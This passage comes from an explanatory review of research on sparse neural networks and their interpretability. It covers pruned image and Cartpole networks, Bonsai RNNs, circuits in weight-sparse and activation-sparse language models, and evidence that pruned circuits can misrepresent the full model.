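The researchers also pruned a convolutional network, which applies small sets of weights called filters at every position in an image. It had three convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer. After pruning, 187 of its 29,742 weights remained and its accuracy was 80 per cent, but the graph for the digit 7 alone still had 1,659 vertices. A filter in the first layer is applied at 26 × 26 positions, so a single weight can appear in the calculation 676 times.

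| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers pruned | 539 (2%) | 90.5% | 963 vertices for all ten digits, hard to follow |
| First layer left whole | about 25,100 (95%) | 93.5% | Clear in one diagram per digit |
| Convolutional | 187 (0.6%) | 80% | 1,659 vertices for one digit |

The clearest network had by far the most weights, and the network with the fewest weights had a huge graph. How easy a network is to read depends on how many separate steps the reader has to trace. That number depends on which weights are zero and on how much of the calculation a picture can replace.

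Even a very short calculation can be hard to understand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues gave people a worksheet listing every multiplication and addition in a ReLU network with two to five inputs and three neurons per hidden layer. Of the 930 participants who passed a basic attention check and said they had tried their best, 556 worked out the correct yes-or-no output. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output without letting participants redo the worksheet. Only 499 were right, which is no better than guessing. With decision trees, more than 700 were right on each task.

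These networks were not sparse, the participants had no special training, and a researcher who spends days on a diagram would probably do better. Still, the two tasks measure different things. A person can follow each step a network takes on one input without knowing what it would do with another. An explanation of how the network works should tell them what it would do with other inputs.

### What a missing path proves

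The 2020 researchers also graphed the network of an agent for Cartpole, a simple control task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of turning. After pruning, the network did not use the cart's velocity, and the agent still achieved the maximum score.

This is the firmest kind of conclusion we can draw by eye. Without an unbroken path to the output, velocity can't affect the agent's actions in any situation, and no experiment is needed to confirm it. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* similarly argues that setting weights to zero is a simple way to be sure that most parts of a network don't interact. The weights must be exactly zero, though, and in the drawings by Liu and colleagues, a connection that seems to be missing may just be too thin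 to see.

The drawing doesn't show whether the agent used velocity before pruning, since retraining could have taught it to manage without it. It also doesn't show that velocity is irrelevant to the task. This version of Cartpole stops after 200 steps, so an agent that lets the cart drift slowly might get a perfect score but fail a longer test.

A network can still recognise a digit when no path connects the pixels to that digit's output, because the pixels can affect the other outputs. In the digit classifier with the whole first layer, the output for 2 was −2.39 on every image. The network chooses the digit with the highest output, so it classifies an image as a 2 whenever the other nine outputs all fall below −2.39.

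Liu and colleagues saw the same thing happen during training with their length-weighted L1 penalty. Their network had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. At first, useful connections led to the outputs for both classes, but later they led to only one. A sparsity penalty encourages this arrangement because a fixed output needs no incoming weights, while ordinary training creates no particular pressure towards it. The final network had six useful hidden neurons. When the researchers set each of its visible weights to zero in turn, the boundary between the classes changed and some points ended up on the wrong side. This test was needed to show that the visible connections mattered, because the drawing alone could not establish that.

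Reading by eye also produces plausible but untested explanations. The 2020 digit drawings suggest that the network recognises most digits by ruling out the others. For example, the neurons that count against a 1 respond strongly to ink near the bottom edge. MNIST images are centred on the digit's centre of mass. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so its stem can extend lower than a 1 does, and the network could use this to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues interpreted their MNIST network in a similar way, because most weights in its middle layer were negative. That network was 98.0 per cent accurate, compared with 98.5 per cent without the penalty.

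If the explanation for 1 and 7 is right, moving a 1 down by a few pixels should lower its score, and a network trained on images centred differently should learn different detectors. Checks like these would test whether the reading of the diagram matches how the network works.

### Bonsai networks

Some of the most readable diagrams come from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs* describes how a programmer trained such networks on short logic problems and pruned them into "Bonsai networks."

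An ordinary L1 penalty worked badly. The programmer's best guess was that the networks' custom activation function needs large weights to represent logic gates, and L1 charges 15 times as much for a weight of 1.5 as for a weight of 0.1. The replacement charges roughly this amount for each weight, before averaging:

0.1 × [tanh(100 × (|w| − 0.1)) + 1] + 0.001 × |w|

The part in square brackets is close to 0 for weights well below 0.1 and close to 2 for weights well above it. The penalty is 0.2003 for a weight of 0.3 and 0.2015 for a weight of 1.5, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero weights. The bracketed part is almost flat for large weights, so gradient descent can't use it to shrink them. The small L1 term at the end provides the gradient that does.

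The networks usually learned their task perfectly within 15 minutes, but their graphs were too messy to read until the programmer left one training run going for several hours. In that run, the penalty stayed level for thousands of batches and then suddenly fell, while the error stayed close to zero. So a network can give perfect answers for a long time using connections it later loses, and the diagram depends on when training stops.

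After training, the programmer deleted small weights, using the highest threshold at which the network still gave the right outputs in tens of thousands of random tests. The programmer then removed the neurons that no longer led to an output. Most of the networks lost more than 90 per cent of their weights.

One network had to output −1, −1, 1 repeatedly. The programmer expected three state units passing their values around a ring, but the network's diagram showed a solution that used only two. These units, A and B, are each either true (1) or false (−1). At every step the network outputs B, sets A to true if A and B were equal and false otherwise, and sets B to the opposite of the old A. It can be checked by hand that, starting with A true and B false, the network outputs false, false and true, then returns to its starting state.

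Another network had to report whether a sequence of brackets was balanced. One of its state units falls by 0.04 for each opening bracket and rises by 0.04 for each closing one. A second unit switches between slightly positive and slightly negative at every step, and the programmer wasn't sure why. Brackets can balance only after an even number of steps, so the second unit may help to separate a balanced sequence from one with a single open bracket, which differ by only 0.04 in the first unit.

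The hardest problem the programmer solved this way had three inputs. One input switched the network between four logic gates, and the network had to apply the current gate to the other two inputs. The programmer could read how the network kept track of the gate. One state unit cycles through low, zero, high, zero while another cycles through high, high, low, low, and together they give four different combinations. The programmer could not read the part that applied the gate, which had two neurons with six inputs each. Another network, meant to imitate a miniature computer processor, never learned its task.

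The diagrams are simple partly because of the activation function. A single neuron can compute exclusive-or or select between two inputs based on a third, so some of the complexity is inside the neurons instead of in the wiring. In *Growing Bonsai Networks with RNNs*, the online discussion of the project, a commenter doubted that such an elaborate function makes a network more interpretable. The programmer also explained there that finding a good starting point required repeating the training many times. The published diagrams are therefore successes picked from many attempts, and they don't show how often the method produces a readable network.

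### Putting names to neurons

In logic problems, each signal is close to true or false, but in most other networks, a reader who has traced a path still has to work out what its neurons respond to. Dodge, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) chose an architecture that makes this easier in *RNN Architecture Learning with Sparse Regularization*. They trained recurrent networks to classify product reviews as positive or negative, with each hidden unit scoring how well the text matches a flexible phrase pattern. They applied a group penalty in which each group contained the weights for one step of one pattern, then removed the groups with a norm below 0.1 and continued training without the penalty.

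One network shrank from 24 patterns to three and was 88 per cent accurate. To interpret the patterns, Dodge and colleagues listed the training phrases with the highest and lowest scores. The first pattern separated phrases like "not worth it" from "extremely pleased", and the second separated "miserable" from "superb". The third had no coherent meaning, although many of its phrases contained words such as "bad" or "best". Much of the clarity of the first two patterns comes from the architecture, because every unit was a phrase detector before the penalty removed anything.

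Frankle and Bau tested on a much larger scale whether pruning makes neurons easier to name. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, by deleting its smallest weights and resetting the rest to their values from early in training, much as the 2020 researchers did with their digit classifier. They then examined 2,048 units in its later layers, counting a unit as interpretable if the image regions where it was most active overlapped with the regions labelled as a concept, such as a colour or an object, by more than 5 per cent of their combined area. Pruning didn't raise the number of interpretable units.

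This method removes single weights, so the number of units stays the same. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017) reports that pruning whole filters instead removed ones that looked like duplicates of others. That leaves fewer filters to inspect, even if the remaining ones are no clearer than before.

The later studies of pruned image classifiers described in the first section used other measures, so they don't directly replicate this result, but they do show how a readability score can be misleading. In the two convolutional networks that Cassano and colleagues pruned, the heatmap scores held steady or rose as accuracy fell. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* points out that a network could sort images mainly by colour, which would make its units easy to predict but its answers nearly useless.

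Frankle and Bau also checked whether units still matched the same concepts after pruning. With 89 per cent of the weights removed, nearly 80 per cent of the units that had been interpretable in the dense network were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those matched the same concept as before. So a little over half of the original labels still applied to the same unit. Both networks shared their early training, which probably made them more alike than separately trained networks would be. Even so, someone who used the pruned network to label the dense network's units would get many of them wrong.

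## Sparse language models and their circuits

Pruning an ordinary image classifier did not make its units easier to name. Gao and colleagues instead looked for the circuit behind one narrow behaviour at a time in their weight-sparse language models. Their circuits are the best-known evidence that a person can follow the paths in a sparse network, although they made the models sparse with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, not an L1 or group penalty.

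### Paths in a transformer

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each place in the list is a channel. At the start, the channels hold values that depend only on the token. Each layer in turn adds to these values. A neuron takes its inputs from a token's channels and adds its output to the same token's channels. After the last layer, the model converts the values in the last token's channels into a probability for every possible next token.

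Only attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key and turns the results into shares that add up to 1, so that the best matches get the largest shares. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

A path can therefore run from an earlier token through its channels and neurons, across an attention head to the last token, and on to the prediction. The share of attention that the head gives the earlier token plays the same role as the on/off state of a ReLU neuron, except that it can take any value between 0 and 1.

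### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. Over the first half of training, they steadily lowered the hard limit on nonzero weights, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Gradual tightening helped only when the researchers also raised the learning rate as they removed weights. Another rule kept at least four nonzero weights on every neuron so that fewer neurons would stop working. This rule made the predictions slightly worse, and the researchers suspect it preserves some neurons the model doesn't need. The rule might account for some of the weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could ablate with almost no effect.

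The models' activations are also mildly sparse, because each stage of the calculation keeps only the quarter with the largest absolute values. One component, a table of about 4.2 million numbers, stays dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. The sparsest models in the main comparison have only 0.9 million nonzero weights, so a sizeable part of the model lies outside the sparse paths. The table is easy to interpret, though, because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens.

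Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. In the Bonsai networks, by contrast, a very long training run made the diagram readable. The difference may come from the training method, since a penalty can keep removing connections after the error has stopped falling, while a hard limit leaves their number unchanged.

Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth L0 penalty with a learned gate on each weight, like the one Aliee and colleagues used. On a small language-modelling task, it gave a slightly higher loss than the hard limit at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties often closed all the gates, which stopped the model from learning, so the researchers had to limit the penalty. The comparison didn't include an L1 or group penalty, so it isn't evidence that either would fail.

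### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must decide which operation can follow a variable's name, based on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers pruned the trained model to the fewest nodes that could still do it. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads a value from a channel or adds a value to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron with one input channel and one output channel therefore accounts for three nodes and two edges.

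Like Bhaskar and colleagues, they froze the weights and learned a mask, but theirs switches nodes instead of connections:

1. Give each node a number between −1 and 1, and keep the node if the number is positive.
2. Mean-ablate every other node, using its average over the training text.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to lower the task loss plus a small charge for each node kept.
4. Search for the number of nodes that brings the task loss to 0.15.

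A loss of 0.15 means the pruned model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. A coin toss between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. The same mask applies to every token in every example, so the circuit has to work for the whole task, not just one prompt.

The search takes a lot of tuning. Gao and colleagues made 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, and the early runs generally gave poor results. Each circuit is therefore the smallest one the search found, and a smaller one may exist.

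The baseline method ranked nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the task loss and kept the highest-ranked. The learned masks found much smaller circuits at every target loss. One likely reason is that the baseline scores each node separately. If two nodes do the same job, both may score well, while a learned mask can drop one of them. Dropping it makes the circuit easier to read, but the smallest circuit can then leave out a path the intact model uses.

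Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Part of this difference comes from counting edges rather than nodes. Ten channels feeding ten neurons make 100 edges in a dense model, but only ten if one weight in ten is nonzero. The sparse circuits are still easier to trace because they have fewer connections, but the comparison doesn't show that the sparse model uses one-sixteenth as many neurons for a task.

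Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Drori (2026, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*) replicated the main results but questioned whether the circuits match the models' true computations.

### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, from two models, and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. The clearest circuit closes a string of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, as Python requires. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, while the average circuit sizes they plotted for sparse models range from about 500 to 4,000 edges.

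OpenAI describes the circuit in four steps, and Gao and colleagues identify the neurons and channels involved:

1. The opening quotation mark sets one of two channels, depending on whether it is single or double.
2. Two neurons in the first layer, one for each kind of mark, convert this into two new signals. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds, while the "quote type" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
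3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the opening mark gets the largest share however much text follows it.
4. The head adds the quote type to a channel of the last token. A positive number there favours a double mark and a negative number favours a single one.

Suppose the quote type is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for all other tokens, and the head gives 0.9 of its attention to the opening mark. The head's output is then 0.9 for a double-quoted string and −0.9 for a single-quoted one. The sign determines which closing mark the model should predict, and the text inside the string contributes nothing because its tokens have a value of 0.

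The circuit's main components are the two neurons, one query–key channel and one value channel. They have 41 edges, of which this circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues consider this few enough that someone might find the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. The components may also serve other functions through the remaining 32 edges. The task is narrow because it covers only strings that open directly after a parenthesis, a combination the model treats as a single token.

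The researchers checked parts of the explanation on ordinary code as well as on the task. The channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this channel because it was especially clear, and other nodes were less clear. They also tested the claim that the query is constant. Deleting the query raised the loss by 0.000147 per token, while replacing it with a constant raised it by 0.000026. The constant therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the query's contribution, and the rest depends on the text in a way that the diagram omits.

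### Counting brackets

Another task is to end a list in Python code with one closing bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is nested inside another list. According to Gao and colleagues, the circuit uses an average to estimate how many brackets are open.

Each opening bracket sets three channels, which one attention head adds to form its value. The head's query is close to zero, so every token gets the same share of attention and the output is the average of this value over all the tokens so far. If the value is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for everything else, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2. The head stores this average in a channel that the researchers call the nesting depth.

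A second head turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, which has a fixed strength and absorbs attention when no token matches the query well. If one token competes with a sink of strength 10, a match of 8 gives the token a 0.12 share of the attention, and a match of 12 gives it 0.88. A fairly small change in depth can therefore switch the head from nearly off to nearly on. When the head is on, the model predicts two closing brackets.

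The researchers could use this explanation to predict errors and test for them, because an average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the second head switches on at a depth of 0.15. If an earlier stray bracket gave a flat list two opening brackets in 12 tokens, the depth would be 0.17, and the model would close the list twice. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens would have a depth of only 0.05, so the model would close it once.

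The model made both errors. When Gao and colleagues put a comment with an unmatched bracket before a flat list, the model predicted two closing brackets. When they lengthened nested lists, the depth signal weakened and the model eventually predicted one closing bracket instead of two. The long-list test used the unpruned model, so it shows that the full model makes the mistake predicted from the circuit, and that the mistake tracks the size of the depth signal. This is stronger evidence than showing that the circuit can do the task on its own. Few other interpretations of a sparse network have passed a test like this.

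Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This fits the idea that dense models also count brackets by averaging, but they could make the same mistake for a different reason, since the signal from two brackets might fade in a long text under many other methods.

Reducing the diagram to seven nodes and four edges took manual work. The researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges between them, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They argue that the omitted parts mostly amplify signals already in the diagram. To check this for the omitted attention layer, they replaced its contribution to the depth channel with a simple multiple of the earlier signal plus a constant. That raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. Amplification therefore explains most, but not all,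 of what the omitted layer adds to this channel.

Even the six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They only partly explain the third circuit, which must track whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value. Later, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type to the last token. These two heads use seven channels with 100 edges.

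The depth channel also shows why naming a node may not be enough to explain it. Different values of the channel stand for different depths. When Gao and colleagues restricted each node in their circuits to two values, the circuits often still worked, but they generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights. Greater weight sparsity made the circuits smaller, but it also made their signals harder to treat as on or off.

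### When a single weight matters

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore used a model's ordinary text to write short rules for when a weight matters.

They ablated a weight and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at each token. They then gave a language model the text around the tokens that accounted for 90 per cent of the change, up to eight tokens on each side. The language model proposed 100 rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

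To score a rule, they ablated the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule held:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They calculated a second number, the inverse, in the same way, but restored the weight only where the rule did *not* hold. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400, and ablating the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9.

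A weight passed if its best rule had a recovery of at least 0.75 and held at no more than half the tokens. Without the limit on tokens, a rule that was almost always true would have a recovery close to 1 but be uninformative. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would have a recovery of about 0.5.

With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit one piece of text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim split their text into 12 slices. They chose the rule on one slice, then tested it on a second and finally on the remaining ten. The strictest measure, the *robust rate*, counts a weight only if its average score on those ten slices is at least 0.75 and clearly above the noise.

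| Model | Passes on the text used to choose the rule | Passes on one new slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the rates are percentages of the nonzero weights in a sample of the feed-forward layers. The range the paper's abstract gives for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent, is not the robust rate. Repeated testing affects the dense models most, eliminating nearly all their apparent successes.

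The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Out of 10,000 possible weights, the sparse model has about 200 that are not zero. At the robust rates, about 19 of these have a reliable rule and 181 don't. In the dense model, about 150 have a rule and 9,850 don't. Sparse training therefore left far fewer unexplained weights, but it didn't produce more weights with a rule.

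Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to explain. Among sparse-model weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter had a robust rule. The true share may be higher, because the rules could test only nearby tokens. Access to more tokens improved the rule for one weight in the string-closing circuit, which makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models in the table stayed in the same order.

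The method also gives a separate check on the string-closing circuit. In the diagram by Gao and colleagues, one channel feeds the neuron for double quotation marks and another feeds the neuron for single ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the weights on these two connections at 0.99 and 0.98, using rules they chose without reference to the task. Some other weights into the same neurons scored much lower, at 0.34 and 0.00. The weights on the known path are therefore the easy ones to explain, and explaining them still leaves some of the neurons' other inputs unexplained.

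A neuron's label can also hide differences between its connections. One neuron in the same model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for numbers with two or three digits. Paths through that neuron can therefore carry different information, even though "detects digits" fairly describes the neuron as a whole.

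### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

Another way to simplify a language model is to keep its weights dense but let very few neurons be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model this way on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token the model keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Because so few neurons can be active together, training favours neurons that each respond to something specific.

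To measure how easily the neurons can be described, the researchers had a language model describe each neuron from the text that activated it most strongly. It then used only that description to decide which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score for 100 random neurons from the sparse model was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than extra width.

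The test may favour the sparse model somewhat. Its neurons are inactive on nearly all tokens, so a description of their strongest examples may cover most of their activity. Neurons in a dense model can have many weaker activations that such a description misses. Even so, the researchers looked at 20 random neurons themselves and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story.

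Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. They added neurons to a circuit until it produced at least 95 per cent of the original probability with all other neurons set to zero. For this prompt, 11 neurons were enough. Some respond to words such as "for" and "something", one responds to hunger, and others make verbs or "eat" itself more likely. When the hunger neuron was made strongly negative, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

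They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Counting the first, 15 of the 16 circuits reached the target with at most 50 neurons, with a median size of 12 and a range from 3 to 49. Zero ablation is a more natural choice here than in most models because these neurons are usually zero. At most 40 neurons are on for each token, so a ten-token prompt activates no more than 400 of the model's 40,960. Setting the others to zero changes nothing because they are already zero.

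Small circuits that reproduced a prediction were not always necessary for it. For a sentence ending in "looked in the", three neurons reproduced 96 per cent of the probability of "mirror", but ablating them left 90 per cent of it, so the model evidently has other paths to the same word. With 20 neurons in each circuit, ablation cut the probability to a fifth or less for 11 of the 16 prompts. As a control, the researchers ablated 11 random neurons on the "eat" prompt, which had almost no effect. This is a weak test if they drew from the whole model, since about 99 per cent of the neurons are off for that prompt. Sampling only from active neurons would be a better control.

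### A model with known units

Korznikov and colleagues built their model mainly to test other methods. Each layer's feed-forward output is exactly the sum of contributions from eight known neurons, so they could check whether a method that uses only activations recovers those neurons. They tested two common methods, a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's output from a few learned parts, and a transcoder, which is trained to predict the output from the layer's input. They gave each method the right number of units and the right number active at once.

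The researchers compared each neuron's true output weights with the closest match that each method found. A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465, so even the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately. The sparse autoencoder could describe the output fairly accurately using parts that don't match the neurons that produced it.

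They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse layers. It reproduced the sparse layer's output with a relative squared error of about 8 per cent, but its neurons didn't correspond to the originals one by one. A typical sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, and a typical dense neuron with about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body parts, time expressions, verbs after "they", and the words "again" and "in" after "together". A readable sparse network therefore doesn't guarantee that the same paths exist in a dense one, even one trained to copy it.

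### Fewer connections or clearer neurons

*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defines circuit sparsity as having few connections between features. Weight sparsity guarantees this if each neuron and channel counts as a feature, but activation sparsity doesn't. In the model by Korznikov and colleagues, any two layers have 67 million pairs of neurons between them, and none of the connections has to be zero. For a single token, though, only eight neurons are active in each layer, so only 64 pairs are active.

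The two kinds of sparsity therefore support different claims about paths. In a weight-sparse model, as in the pruned Cartpole network, a researcher can use one diagram to rule out a path for every input. In an activation-sparse model, the active neurons change from token to token, so the researcher has to find the paths again for each prompt, but the neurons on them are easier to name. Weight sparsity is not designed to make neurons easier to name, and Gao and colleagues report that in their more complex circuits, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Weight-sparse models also need far more compute to train than dense models of similar ability.

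The two teams' circuits are not directly comparable, although both teams report some with about 12 parts. The string-closing circuit works for every example of its task, and its nodes include the attention channels that carry the signal. A typical circuit in the activation-sparse model reproduces one prediction and includes only neurons, while the attention heads remain active outside the circuit. Its edges represent measured effects between neurons rather than single weights.

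Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity to a weight-sparse model improved the trade-off between prediction accuracy and circuit size, but adding too much made it worse again.

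## Are the recovered paths the ones the network used?

Researchers find circuits in weight-sparse language models by searching for a mask that lets a few nodes do the task alone. If they find one, those nodes are sufficient for the task, but the full model may do it another way. Drori repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on new models and tasks to see how often this happens, and found circuits that were small, readable and accurate but misrepresented the model.

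### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori trained the sparse models on simple short stories, with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights rather than an L1 or group penalty. In the easiest task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita was at the store," and continues with "he" or "she". In the second, it chooses "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the third, it ends a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. At the same loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

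Drori used zero ablation for the rest of the experiments because it nearly always gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues use.

One test changed the right answers in the "he" or "she" task. The model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No story continues like that, so the model had no reason to learn the rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

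The nonsense circuit had to be larger, which is mildly reassuring. But the model presumably contains nodes that respond to the gender of a name and others that make "is" or "when" more likely, and a mask can connect them by removing everything else. There are many possible masks to search, since a model with 10,000 nodes would have about 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30 nodes.

### Nodes that change their meaning

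One of Drori's circuits for choosing "he" or "she" uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head attends evenly to the whole clause. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average carries the name's gender. Someone who read this diagram would conclude that the model averages over the clause, when it actually looks up the name.

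Individual nodes also behaved differently in the circuits than in the full model. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node is negative on female names and near zero on everything else, but in the full model it is positive on male names. In a circuit for the same task, another node's activation at the last token depends on the gender of the first name and adjusts the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, its activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't have that function there. A third node separates questions from statements only after pruning.

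A label based on how a node behaves in the circuit can therefore be wrong about how it behaves in the unpruned model. The long-list test by Gao and colleagues avoided this problem because it used the unpruned model.

### The wrong rule for the right answers

The two-name task has prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name. On those prompts, matching the pronoun to the first name's gender gives the right answer, and so does choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. If Samuel replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second rule gives "her".

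The largest model was right on 89 per cent of the mixed prompts and 81 per cent of the same-gender ones, so it must rely mostly on the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times, changing only the starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits had the wrong rule, since they gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, but others had the right one. A researcher could not have told the two kinds apart by their loss on the pruning data.

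The model may contain traces of the wrong rule, since both rules help on mixed prompts. In that case the circuit's parts are real, but treating them as the main influence is a mistake because their influence is minor. Also pruning on same-gender prompts would probably fix this example, but only a researcher who had already thought of the second rule would know to include them.

### The normalisation loophole

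Part of the problem comes from normalization, a step unrelated to the task. Before a transformer turns the last token's channels into a prediction, it divides them all by a number proportional to their overall size. Pruning reduces that size, so the division magnifies whatever is left.

Suppose many nodes in the full model add up to a signal of 1 in favour of the right word, while everything else in the channels has a size of 10. The overall size is √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05, and dividing the signal by it gives 0.10. Suppose a circuit keeps only 0.2 of the signal, but everything else shrinks to 0.5. The overall size is then 0.54, and the divided signal is 0.37. The circuit therefore favours the right word almost four times as strongly as the full model does, even though its signal before division is only a fifth as large.

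Drori closed this loophole by running the full model on each batch, recording the numbers it divided by, and using the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be only 0.02. The circuits became much larger at the same loss, so the old ones had relied heavily on the loophole. On same-gender prompts in the two-name task, the new circuits did better than the old ones in the largest model but worse in a smaller model. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them in all 100 runs, so one lucky or unlucky choice of settings may explain the difference. Closing the loophole was not enough to make the circuits faithful.

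The original procedure has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues found that pruned models were often badly calibrated, so they rescaled and shifted each pruned model's final scores. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. If a circuit scores the right answer 0.1 higher than the wrong one, it gives the right answer a probability of 52 per cent. Multiplying the scores by 20 raises this to 88 per cent without adding any information to the circuit.

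Drori blames the pruning method for all these failures and says they reveal little about whether sparse training is a good idea. Zero ablation may also have made them worse. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit it produced for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. The experiments therefore show that the published string-closing circuit's size and accuracy are not enough to establish that it is right, but they don't show that it is wrong. It is also unclear whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits than dense ones under a pruning method that tests for faithfulness.

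### Masks that replace training

Earlier work on image classifiers gave good reason to worry that learning a mask can create an ability the network lacked. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues took networks with random, untrained weights and changed only which weights were on. They gave each weight a probability of being kept and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. An untrained network gets about 10 per cent of handwritten digits right by chance, but with a well-chosen mask it did far better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such masks reached 65.4 per cent, according to *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). In that paper, Ramanujan and colleagues matched the accuracy of a trained dense network by masking alone. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) cites later theoretical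 results consistent with these findings.

The random networks had no mechanism for recognising digits, so the search for a mask must have created one. These masks turn individual weights on or off across the whole network, which gives them far more freedom than a choice of 12 nodes, so they don't show that a search could find the string-closing circuit in a random model. An easy test is to prune a copy of the model with random weights. If that fails or requires a much larger circuit, the real circuit depends at least partly on training.

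### Paths that only pruning turns on

A search can create paths in a trained network as well. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, measured this in VGG-16, a large image classifier with ReLU neurons. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for a small set of neurons that could reproduce the network's response, then counted how many of those neurons had been off in the full network.

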